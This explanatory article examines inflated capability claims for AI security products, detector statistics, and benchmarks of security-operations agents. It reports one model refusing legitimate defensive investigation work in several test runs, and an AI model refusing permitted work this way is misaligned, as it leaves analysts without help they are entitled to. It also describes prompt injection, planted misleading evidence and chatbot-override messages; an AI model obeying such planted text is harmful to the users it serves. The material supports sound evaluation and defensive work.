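# Inflated capability claims for AI security products and how regulators respond

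## What AI security products are and what their sellers claim

AI security products use machine learning to find threats such as weapons, malicious programs and fraud. Machine learning software picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some products only raise an alarm for people to handle, while others investigate the alarm, close the case or cut off an attacker on their own. Buyers include schools, hospitals, stadiums, police departments and private companies. Measuring how well a detector works takes many trials with realistic threats, which a school or small firm cannot easily run, so buyers rely heavily on what the seller tells them. US regulators have accused some sellers of claiming more than the evidence supported.

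### The products

Evolv Express, from the Massachusetts company Evolv, is a walk-through scanner that screens people for weapons at entrances. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Evolv's selling point was that visitors could keep their coats on and their pockets full, so the software has to tell a gun from a laptop or a water bottle by the signals alone.

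ZeroEyes, another American company, connects its gun detection software to a building's existing security cameras. The software can detect a visible gun but not one hidden under a coat. According to ZeroEyes' *Visual Firearm Detection*, the software analyses the live feed, an analyst in the company's operations centre checks each detection, and a confirmed one goes out as an alert to staff and police, often within seconds.

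ShotSpotter detects gunfire on city streets using acoustic sensors on roofs and lamp posts. New York City had more than 2,000 of these sensors at the time of the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. According to ShotSpotter, computers filter out noises such as fireworks and helicopters, and a reviewer then listens to the remaining sounds and compares their waveforms with the usual pattern of gunfire. The reviewer can confirm or change the computer's classification and is meant to do so in less than 60 seconds. Both ShotSpotter and ZeroEyes have a person review alerts before they reach the police, so an accuracy figure for the alerts police receive measures the combined performance of the software and its reviewers.

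Malware and intrusion detection runs on computers, login systems and cloud services. CrowdStrike (2025) describes a 2025 test in which a mock attacker used stolen credentials to enter an Amazon cloud account, created an administrator role and started a new server. Falcon, CrowdStrike's detection product, flagged the sequence within seconds, blocked the credentials and shut the server down.

Such tools can produce more alerts than people have time to read. The team that sorts through these alerts and responds to them is called a security operations centre (SOC). Sellers now offer AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, to take over part of this work. Risky Business' *Dropzone AI*, a product profile, describes an agent that receives an alert, queries the relevant logs and security tools, and then either dismisses the alert as false or escalates it to a person. The agent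 doesn't need a prewritten script because it builds each investigation from the alert and the available data.

Other agents look for flaws in software before an attacker finds them. Such an agent might read the code of a web server, find a function that copies more data than its memory can hold, and build an input that crashes the server as proof. Guardrails are filters sold to protect an AI model itself by blocking harmful or manipulated inputs and outputs. A bank might place one in front of its customer chatbot to stop messages that tell the model to ignore its instructions and reveal someone else's balance.

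Fraud detectors search transactions for signs of deceit. Kubient, a New York advertising technology company, sold one called KAI. KAI purportedly detected advertisement views that came from software instead of people, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024) filed against Kubient's former chief executive by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets.

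Many AI security tools work, and their abilities are growing. In January 2026, Police Magazine (2026) carried a release in which ZeroEyes reported more than 1,000 verified alerts since 2023, each for a gun that its software had detected and a person had confirmed. The count comes from the seller and doesn't include the guns the cameras missed or the harmless objects analysts had to rule out. Still, a product that has found a thousand guns clearly works to some extent. Buyers need to know whether a given claim about it matches the evidence.

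### Five kinds of claim

The most basic claim is that a product contains AI. Kubient told investors in 2020 that its product KAI was "powered by machine learning", in a quarterly report that the SEC quotes. Outsiders can hardly check such a claim, because a learned model and a list of hand-written rules may look the same to a buyer. The claim is also little evidence of quality. The research firm Gartner (2017) advised software vendors to use the simplest approach that could do the job, saying that proven, less complex methods met many customers' needs.

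Sellers usually state how well a product detects threats as a percentage. ShotSpotter advertised a "97% accuracy rate, including a 0.5% false positive rate" over two years and across all its customers. It based the figure on reports from police departments, so the figure depends on police noticing and reporting errors. ShotSpotter also said that a data science firm, Edgeworth Analytics, had confirmed the result. The 97% figure appears again in *ShotSpotter Questions Myths and Facts*, published under the company's present name, SoundThinking. "Accuracy" also has no fixed meaning across the industry. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its Charlotte AI agent sorts alerts with over 98% accuracy, which a footnote defined as the share of the agent's decisions that matched those of CrowdStrike's own experts. Under this definition, a mistake made by both the agent and the experts counts as accurate.

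Other claims concern how much a product does without people. Torq, which sells software for security operations centres, writes that its platform can "close 95% of Tier 1 cases completely autonomously". Tier 1 is the first and most routine level of alert review. The figure counts closed cases, which may include cases closed incorrectly, so a buyer would also want the unaided completion rate, which is the share of tasks a system finishes correctly with no human step.

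Sellers claim that their products' autonomy saves customers hours or money. Evolv told customers that its scanners cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors, according to the FTC. CrowdStrike promised that Charlotte AI would eliminate "more than 40 hours of manual work per week on average". According to its footnotes, CrowdStrike multiplied the average number of alerts the agent sorts by five minutes, its own team's estimate of the time each alert takes. Forty hours therefore corresponds to 480 alerts a week, and a team with only 100 would save a little over eight hours. The formula leaves out the time analysts spend checking the agent's decisions or fixing its mistakes, but because CrowdStrike published it, buyers can put in other numbers.

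Finally, sellers cite outside tests and official designations. CrowdStrike headlined its results in the 2025 evaluations by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, as "100% Detection, 100% Protection, and Zero False Positives". MITRE re-enacted the methods of two known attackers, a criminal group and a Chinese espionage group, so the perfect score applies to those re-enactments. ZeroEyes displays a designation from the US Department of Homeland Security under the SAFETY Act, a law on anti-terrorism technology, and describes it as reserved for vetted products. A school can learn from this that a government department has reviewed the system, but not what share of guns the system detects.

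### AI-washing

AI-washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means overstating how environmentally friendly a product is. Gartner was using it by July 2017, though some accounts trace it to the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, in 2019. Gartner had counted more than 1,000 vendors that called themselves AI vendors or said they used AI, and complained that they applied the label "a little too indiscriminately". In 2026 the press also began using the term in a different sense, for employers who blame layoffs on AI.

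People in the security industry disagree about how common exaggerated AI claims are. SC Media's *What is 'AI washing?'* quotes Ben Bernstein, head of the security company Gutsy, who thought investor pressure was likely driving companies to exaggerate. Wayne Schepens, who runs a marketing firm for security companies, said in the same article that the industry is "pretty good at self-policing", because buyers demand a trial before buying and analysts scrutinise the products. That defence is stronger for a bank with its own security staff than for a school district choosing a scanner.

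Inflated claims vary widely in seriousness, and the most serious are made up entirely. Kubient's share offering documents stated that two large clients had tried its product KAI and that it had caught "approximately 300% more digital ad fraud" than their existing suppliers. The SEC alleges that the clients never handed over any data, that KAI never scanned any, and that the chief executive had employees make up the reports.

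Exaggerated claims overstate an ability that the product does have. Torq, for example, gives its headline figure as "Up to 95%" of cases, but omits "up to" in the sentence about what the platform can do. Without those words, the figure reads as what a buyer should expect, even though the headline would be true if only one customer reached 95% in a good month. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the advertising industry's self-regulatory body has repeatedly encountered other forms of exaggeration, such as companies marketing AI features before releasing them and demonstrations that imply a performance the product cannot reach consistently.

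A claim can mislead by omission even when each word is defensible. Evolv advertised a test by "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the tester to remove unfavourable findings from the report, but disclosed neither fact.

The mildest inflated claims are what lawyers call puffery, praise too vague to be proved true or false and so usually not actionable in law. CrowdStrike's description of its monitoring service as "the gold standard" is an example, because no measurement could refute it. The company's slogan, "We stop breaches", is harder to classify. It is worded as a factual statement but gives no rate or conditions, and a reader could take it as either a promise or a flourish.

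Two federal agencies do most of the policing of such claims in the United States. The FTC protects the people and organisations that buy things. It enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and expects sellers to have substantiation, meaning evidence they hold before they make a factual claim. Many of its recent AI-washing cases concern claims made to other businesses, as Fleischaker notes, and in 2025 it began more than a dozen cases associated with the practice. The SEC protects investors, and it treats a false statement about AI like any other false statement made to them. It brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers that paid $400,000 between them, SC Media reported. The same claim can concern both agencies if a company prints it in both a sales brochure and a share prospectus. A complaint from either agency contains allegations, and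 many cases settle before a court rules on the facts.

### How to measure a detector

Judging a detection claim requires a few measures, all calculated from one table. Suppose a malware detector examines 1,000 files, 50 of which are malicious.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **50 malicious files** | 45 | 5 |
| **950 harmless files** | 95 | 855 |

The detection rate is the share of real threats that a system flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The miss rate is the share it fails to flag, here 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless people, files or events that it flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Sellers often call a false alarm a false positive.

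Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are real threats. The detector raised 140 alarms and 45 were right, so its precision is about 32%, and about two of every three alarms an analyst opens will be for a harmless file. Precision is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate because both depend on the 95 harmless files that set off alarms. The false alarm rate compares those 95 with all the harmless files, while precision depends on how many there are relative to the 45 threats caught.

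The base rate is the share of real threats among everything the system examines, in this case 50 in 1,000, or 5%. It depends on where the buyer installs the product. The same detector would have lower precision in an office where a smaller share of files is malicious.

Most detectors compute a score for each item and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which the sensitivity setting adjusts. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but causes more false alarms. With a lower threshold, the malware detector might catch 49 of the 50 malicious files but also flag 285 harmless ones. Its detection rate would rise from 90% to 98%, its false alarm rate would triple to 30%, and its precision would fall to about 15%. Similarly, according to the complaint that Ferguson summarises, the settings that made Evolv's scanners find weapons more reliably pushed false alarms as high as 50%. A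 seller who quotes the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from a lax one describes performance that the product doesn't achieve at any single setting. The two rates are informative only when reported together and measured at the same setting, since any scanner can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging everyone.

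## Why a high accuracy figure can describe a poor detector

In the malware example above, one file in 20 was malicious. Weapons at a school door and attacks on a company network are hundreds or thousands of times rarer. When threats are that rare, a detector can have a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

### From the detection rate to precision

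Precision follows from three numbers: the detection rate d, the false alarm rate f and the base rate b. Among N people or files, b·N are threats, and the detector flags d·b·N of them. The other (1 − b)·N are harmless, and the detector flags f·(1 − b)·N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels out N and leaves:

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

In a hypothetical school, 1,000 pupils walk through a weapons scanner on each of 180 days, making 180,000 entries a year. Pupils bring a weapon on 20 of those entries, and the scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 18 of the 20 weapons. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the 179,980 harmless entries, which is about 9,000 false alarms. Its precision is 18 out of 9,017 alarms, or 0.2%. Guards would stop about 50 pupils a day and find a weapon once every ten school days.

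Suppose the school chooses a higher sensitivity setting that raises the detection rate to 95% and the false alarm rate to 50%, the highest rate the FTC alleged for Evolv's scanners. The scanner now catches 19 weapons a year and raises about 90,000 false alarms, so its precision falls to 0.02%. Compared with the lower setting, it catches one more weapon a year and leads to about 81,000 more searches.

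Accuracy, in its usual statistical sense, is the share of all decisions that are right. At its normal setting, the scanner is about 95% accurate. A machine that never raised an alarm would be wrong only on the 20 entries with a weapon, so it would be 99.99% accurate while finding no weapons. A seller could also claim that 99.999% of the people the scanner cleared were unarmed, but the figure for the machine that never raised an alarm would still be 99.99%.

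Computer networks have even lower base rates. A company network might have 10 million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, of which 20 are malicious. A detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.01% would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 1,000 harmless events. Its precision would be about 2%, although its false alarm rate is 500 times lower than the school scanner's.

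| Example | Threats | Harmless | d | f | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, one year | 20 | 179,980 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 8,999 | 0.2% |
| School, higher sensitivity | 20 | 179,980 | 95% | 50% | 19 | 89,990 | 0.02% |
| Network, one day | 20 | 9,999,980 | 99% | 0.01% | about 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm without considering how rare the threat is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

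Axelsson then applied the formula to a small office network that records a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would still have 58% of its alarms be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be.

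In the formula, 1 − b is almost 1 when b is tiny, so f must be about as small as d·b for half of the alarms to be real. For the school scanner, that means a false alarm rate of 0.01% instead of 5%. Raising its detection rate from 90% to 100% would catch two more weapons a year, but its precision would still be about 0.2%.

A test that includes many threats can also make precision look far better than it will be in use. If the seller tried the school scanner on 100 armed and 100 unarmed volunteers, it would raise 90 true alarms and five false ones. The seller could then report 95% precision for a scanner whose precision at the school is 0.2%.

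Tests with unrealistically many threats are still common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormally behaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

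### What a perfect score in a small test shows

Suppose a company carries weapons through its scanner 60 times and the scanner catches every one. The company can truthfully report no misses, but the real miss rate may not be zero. A scanner that misses one weapon in 20 still has an almost 5% chance (0.95^60) of catching 60 in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out miss rates above about 5%, but it can't distinguish a scanner that misses 4% of weapons from a perfect one.

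The general form is the rule of three. If something never happens in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial suffers a given side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. A seller needs 300 trials without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show one below 0.1%.

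The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the product will face. If a tester carries the same pistol in the same pocket 60 times, the result is good evidence for that case but little evidence of how well the product detects a knife in a rucksack. Estimating false alarm rates also takes large samples. To support the network detector's rate of 0.01%, a seller would need 30,000 harmless events with no false alarms. The example network produces that many in under five minutes, but a few minutes of traffic would leave out most of what happens in a week, such as backups and software updates.

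### How a test set can flatter a product

Even a large test can mislead if its examples are easier than those in real use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten common faults in how researchers build and test security detectors. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three of the faults in every one. In 90% of the papers, the data didn't properly represent the real problem, at least in part, and 73% used information in training that a real detector wouldn't have had. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the researchers who wrote these papers, all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the faults.

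*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for security research on large language models, using a new list of nine faults. All 72 papers reviewed, from 2023 and 2024, had at least one. However, not every fault inflates a score. The most common, failing to state the exact model version used, mainly makes the work hard to repeat. The counts also concern academic papers, which describe their tests in enough detail for others to find the faults, while a percentage in a sales brochure often comes without that detail.

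Overlap between training and test data can inflate a detector's score. Evertz and colleagues found this overlap in 20 of the 72 papers they examined and thought it likely in another 27. When they deliberately leaked 20% of the test data into a model's training data, its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number, and a perfect score is 1.

Overlap between training and test data can be hard to see. An attacker who guesses passwords creates thousands of nearly identical connections, and researchers who shuffle all the traffic before dividing it will put some of these in each set. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, reproduced this common method on a public dataset from 2017 and got an F1 of 0.997. When Campos instead kept all the traffic from each attack campaign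 in the same set, the best F1 fell to 0.596, and that model caught only 47% of the attack traffic. Wrongly labelled traffic in the dataset was also a problem. On a corrected version, the best model reached an F1 of 0.949 under the same rule.

A detector can also score well because its training data resembles the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors of prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in an email or web page to give an AI agent new instructions. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in one public test set and 2.1% in another. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from the first set. Liu used only attacks that were absent from that training data, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

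But a detector can also score high without overlap. Liu found no shared attacks between the two agent test sets and the training data of another detector, made by Horizon-Labs. That detector caught 82% of the attacks in one test set and all of them in the other. Its developers had trained it on the kind of text that agents read.

Old threats make a test easier because attackers change their methods and the detector has had time to learn the old ones. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector of malicious Android apps trained on samples from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but 62% accurate on apps from 2021. The decline can be much slower. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a standard malware classifier fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. Both papers propose a new detector and compare it with older ones, so the researchers had some interest in showing a decline. But their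 own detectors also got slightly worse on newer files in at least one respect. Sellers can limit the decline by retraining their products, but a buyer still needs to know the dates of both the training data and the test.

The harmless items in a test affect the result as much as the threats do. A scanner will have few false alarms if the volunteers in its test carry only keys and phones, and many more if pupils carry laptops and metal water bottles. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect for prompt injection in *PIDS-Bench*. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on an ordinary test, where it blocked 1.2% of the harmless messages, but it blocked 31% of harmless messages that mentioned topics such as security or instructions. They chose these messages from public collections to be difficult, so 31% isn't a forecast for a typical customer, but a company whose staff often write about security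 might see a similar rate.

A detector may learn to recognise harmless items by an irrelevant feature. Arp and colleagues tested Android malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. One detector caught 96% of the malware, partly by checking whether an app contained the address of Google's store. When all the apps came from Google's store, it caught 85%. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a buyer looking only at accuracy would hardly have noticed that it was missing more malware.

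Most tests also leave out attackers who adapt. A real attacker can buy the product, try different methods against it and use whichever gets through. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adjusted to the detector. Liu likewise used fixed attacks from public collections and describes the detection rates as upper bounds. The false alarm rates don't have this problem because harmless users aren't trying to fool the detector.

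A weak comparison can make an ordinary result look like an advance. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from several neural networks, with a rule that only counted how much traffic passed in each ten-second window. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88% of the attack traffic and the simple rule caught 99.6%. The attack in the test data flooded the network so conspicuously that almost any method would have detected it. This test therefore couldn't justify the more complex product, although it also doesn't show that the simple rule would work against a stealthier attack.

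Liu's measurements show how much better a detector can look when a seller quotes its detection rate from one sensitivity setting and its false alarm rate from another. On the test set where PIGuard did badly, it caught nearly three quarters of the attacks at its default setting but flagged 20% of the harmless items. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 1% but caught only 2.1% of the attacks. A seller could advertise "nearly 75% detection" and "1% false alarms" by taking one real measurement from each setting.

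### When low precision is acceptable

A seller can reply that low precision is acceptable when a miss could lead to deaths, and this is often right. Checking an alarm is worthwhile if the precision multiplied by the harm that a true alarm prevents is greater than the burden of the check. At the school's normal setting, guards check about 500 pupils for each weapon they find. If a check takes two minutes, guards spend about 17 hours per weapon, which few parents would consider too much.

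The higher setting is harder to defend. It catches one more weapon but adds 81,000 false alarms, which take guards about 2,700 hours to handle. A school might still accept this, but it should consider what else the guards could do with those hours, such as watching the side doors. The buyer should judge a more sensitive setting by the extra threats it catches and the extra alarms it causes, because the average over all alarms hides how little the added sensitivity contributes.

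A second check can make a detector with low precision much more useful. Among the 9,017 pupils whom the scanner flags at its normal setting, one in 500 has a weapon, compared with one in 9,000 of all pupils entering. If the school sends the flagged pupils through a second device with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, that device would flag about 17 pupils with weapons and 90 without, for a precision of 16%. The two devices together would catch about 86% of the weapons, slightly fewer than the scanner alone. These figures hold only if the devices make different mistakes. If the same laptops set off both, the second check removes few false alarms.

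The seller's reply fails when the team doesn't have time to check every alarm. The network detector raises about 1,020 a day, which would take 85 hours to check at five minutes each, the time CrowdStrike assumes. A team that can only read 200 of them, picked at random, will find about four of the 20 malicious events, or 20% instead of the 99% in the brochure. The team would find more if the detector ranked real attacks near the top, but the seller would have to demonstrate that ability separately.

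What happens after an alarm also matters. A false alarm that leads to a quick look in a bag does little harm, while one that sends armed police to a school or shuts down a hospital's server can do serious harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for networks, where acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting on an alarm.

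Guards and analysts must also keep taking the alarms seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He took them to suggest that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false, and in the school example 99.8% of the alarms are false.

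## How claims of autonomous operation are made and checked

A security product sold as autonomous may only rank alerts for people to read, or it may disconnect computers without human approval. A product that acts alone needs much stronger evidence because nobody can catch its mistakes before they do harm.

### Levels of autonomy

At the lowest level of autonomy, software ranks alerts by how suspicious they are. At the next level, it investigates an alert and recommends a verdict, and an analyst decides. A more autonomous product prepares an action, such as locking a user's account, and waits for approval. A fully autonomous product acts without waiting for approval. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes a similar scale, from level 0, where analysts handle every alert by hand, to level 4, where AI agents do the work with minimal human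 involvement.

One product can work at several levels of autonomy. Dropzone's agent dismisses alerts on its own, but when it escalates an alert, a person decides what to do. Dismissing an alert carries risk, even though it may seem less drastic than locking an account. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack that the agent dismisses can continue undetected.

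Words such as "triage" and "handle" can describe any level of autonomy, so a claim about one level can easily turn into a claim about the next. Suppose a company tests a tool that recommends verdicts, and analysts agree with 90% of them. The company's website might state that the tool "handles 90% of alerts", and a salesperson might tell a customer that its team will only have to read the other 10%, even though a person checked every verdict in the test. Torq avoids this ambiguity by stating that its platform closes cases "completely autonomously".

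Sellers that claim autonomy may also leave out the people who work for them. ZeroEyes and ShotSpotter disclose that their staff review alerts, but US authorities allege that the founder of the shopping app Nate hid the human workers who completed its "automated" purchases. Hidden reviewers matter to a buyer even when the alerts are accurate, because the service may slow down at night or when many customers need it at once, and strangers may see the buyer's data.

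### Measures of autonomy

Suppose a company's network produces 1,000 alerts a day, 20 of them from real attacks. An AI agent closes 900 alerts on its own and passes the other 100 to analysts, so its seller advertises that it "handles 90% of alerts".

| | Closed by the agent | Passed to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| **20 attack alerts** | 6 | 14 |
| **980 harmless alerts** | 894 | 86 |

The unaided completion rate counts only the alerts that the agent closed correctly, 894 out of 1,000, or 89.4%. The error rate among closed cases is 6 out of 900, or 0.7%. The agent closed 6 of the 20 real attacks, so its miss rate is 30%. The other two figures look excellent despite this because harmless alerts are so common that they largely determine both measures, as they do accuracy.

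The intervention rate is how often a person has to step in, which here is at least 10% of the time. The rate is higher if analysts also reopen cases that the agent closed.

Time spent checking reduces the hours that an agent saves. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need about 83 hours to read a day's 1,000 alerts and about eight hours to read the 100 that the agent passes on. The seller could advertise the difference, 75 hours a day, as time saved. But the company also has to check some of the closed alerts to know whether the agent is working. By the rule of three, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 closed alerts is an attack, analysts would have to review 3,000 of them and find no attacks, which would take 250 hours.

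The damage from an agent's wrong actions depends on what the company allows it to do. If the agent disconnected a computer for every alert it now passes to analysts, it would interrupt harmless work up to 86 times a day. Hours of lost service would measure the damage better than a count of wrong actions, since some computers matter far more than others.

Even with a 30% miss rate, the agent may be worth buying. A team with 20 hours a day can read 240 of the 1,000 alerts, and if it picks them at random, it will find about five attacks. With the agent, the same team could read all 100 escalated alerts and find 14 attacks, then use the remaining time to check about 140 closed alerts and find about one more. The team would catch about three times as many attacks as before. But a buyer couldn't work out the benefit or the miss rate from the claim that the agent "handles 90% of alerts".

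### Tests of agents that handle alerts

Several benchmarks test whether a model can investigate an attack that someone has already identified. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and CrowdStrike, has 609 questions about the recorded behaviour of malware and 588 about published reports on attackers. A model got credit for a question only if it chose all the right options and no wrong ones. Models scored 23–34% on malware and 43–53% on the reports, compared with less than 2% for random guessing. The tests didn't include GPT-5 or Claude 4, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Deason and colleagues also warn against reading the scores as predictions of performance in real use.

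*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) asks an agent 589 questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, and the agent has to find the answers itself by querying 57 tables of security logs. An agent that doesn't reach the answer can still earn partial credit for evidence it finds along the way, so its score isn't the share of questions it answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 0.606 out of 1, compared with 0.293 for the older GPT-4o. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when the researchers removed alerts from other security software, so the agent was relying partly on that software.

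Newer models do much better on a similar test. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public investigation exercise that the software company Splunk released in 2017. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1%. These scores probably overstate the models' ability to investigate a new attack. The exercise is old and public, and models could answer a substantial share of the questions without looking at any logs. The agents also received findings from earlier in the case for 23 of the 31 questions, and a hint after a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models, refused to continue at some point in 5 of its 93 runs, apparently because defensive work triggered its safety rules against misuse. Refusals lower the unaided completion rate, as wrong answers do.

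These results support a claim that current models can help analysts reconstruct a known attack. The questions assume that an attack took place, so the results don't show that an agent can safely close alerts.

Tsegai and colleagues tested how well AI agents decide whether to close an alert or escalate it to an analyst. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a simulated attack, and had the agents investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. They compared five common agent designs, all built on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. One design investigated each alert three times and took the majority verdict. It sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, so a seller could advertise that it handles 91.5% of alerts alone. But it dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts, and even the best of the five designs missed 40.4%.

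The agents' records help explain the misses. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing had happened, when they may only have looked in the wrong place. Making an agent review its own verdict didn't solve the problem. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

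Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent called AIDA in which one component proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides. AIDA needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. On the same alerts with the same model, it missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A buyer who compared the products by the share of alerts they handle alone would choose the design that handled 91.5% over AIDA, which handled 81.6%, even though that design missed 17 times as many attack alerts.

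AIDA's result is promising but narrow, because two kinds of scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The researchers were also testing their own design. In a second simulated attack, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. Its F1 score ranged from 0.098 to 0.952 across five freely available models, so a test result for an agent may no longer hold after the seller replaces the model inside it.

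*SIR-Bench* (2026) covers more varied cases, 794 of them based on 129 anonymised incident patterns. An agent gets no credit for rephrasing the alert without finding new evidence. The agent it tested caught 97.1% of the real incidents and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. At these rates, an agent on the example network above would miss, on average, less than one of the 20 attacks a day and close about 72% of all alerts. This would be a strong product, but its seller couldn't truthfully claim that it handles 90% of alerts.

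Some test sets are too small to give a good estimate of how often a model misses attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 performed best at sorting alerts, but one of the paper's two test sets had only 35 alerts, five of them real attacks. A model that caught all five could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%.

An agent that takes action also has to leave harmless systems alone. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each, in which they could isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts. The evidence included text planted to mislead them. The models took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, even though they correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted. A test that only checked whether they had found the threat would have missed these mistakes. All four models predate February 2026, and newer ones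 may be more careful, but a seller would need to test their actions to show it.

### Studies with working analysts

Benchmarks can't show how people respond to an agent's verdicts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes how Microsoft studied this in a randomised trial of its own agent, which sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. The trial divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to judge. The control group worked without the agent. The second group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. The third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group.

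The figure of 6.5 holds only if nobody reads the emails that the agent judges harmless and the agent makes no mistakes. The product closes these emails by itself, but the analysts in the trial read all of them, and Bono left out the time this took when calculating the gain. Shortening the queue in this way accounted for 83% of the gain. The agent made no mistakes on the study's 93 original emails, but only 11 of them were malicious, and Microsoft's measurements on large samples suggest that it catches about 80% of malicious emails. With that accuracy, the gain falls to about 5 times, or to 3.1 times if 20% of the reported emails are malicious instead of 12%. A threefold gain is still large, so the trial supports a claim that the agent makes analysts more productive.

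It offers less support for leaving the agent to close emails alone. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, it would close the other 20% without anyone seeing them. To test whether analysts would catch such mistakes, Bono changed the agent's verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious". Analysts who saw the wrong verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent close emails it judges not malicious, since analysts tend to agree with it. But the analysts still caught more than half of the agent's mistakes. Whether that is worth their time depends on what a missed email could cost the company.

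*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes about fourteen months in the security operations centre of a large university, where researchers built an AI companion and studied how analysts used it on live cases. The analysts, most of them students, needed to know the university's systems, users and recurring alerts to tell harmless activity from attacks. A new agent starts without this knowledge, so a completion rate from one customer may not carry over to another.

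### Agents that find software flaws

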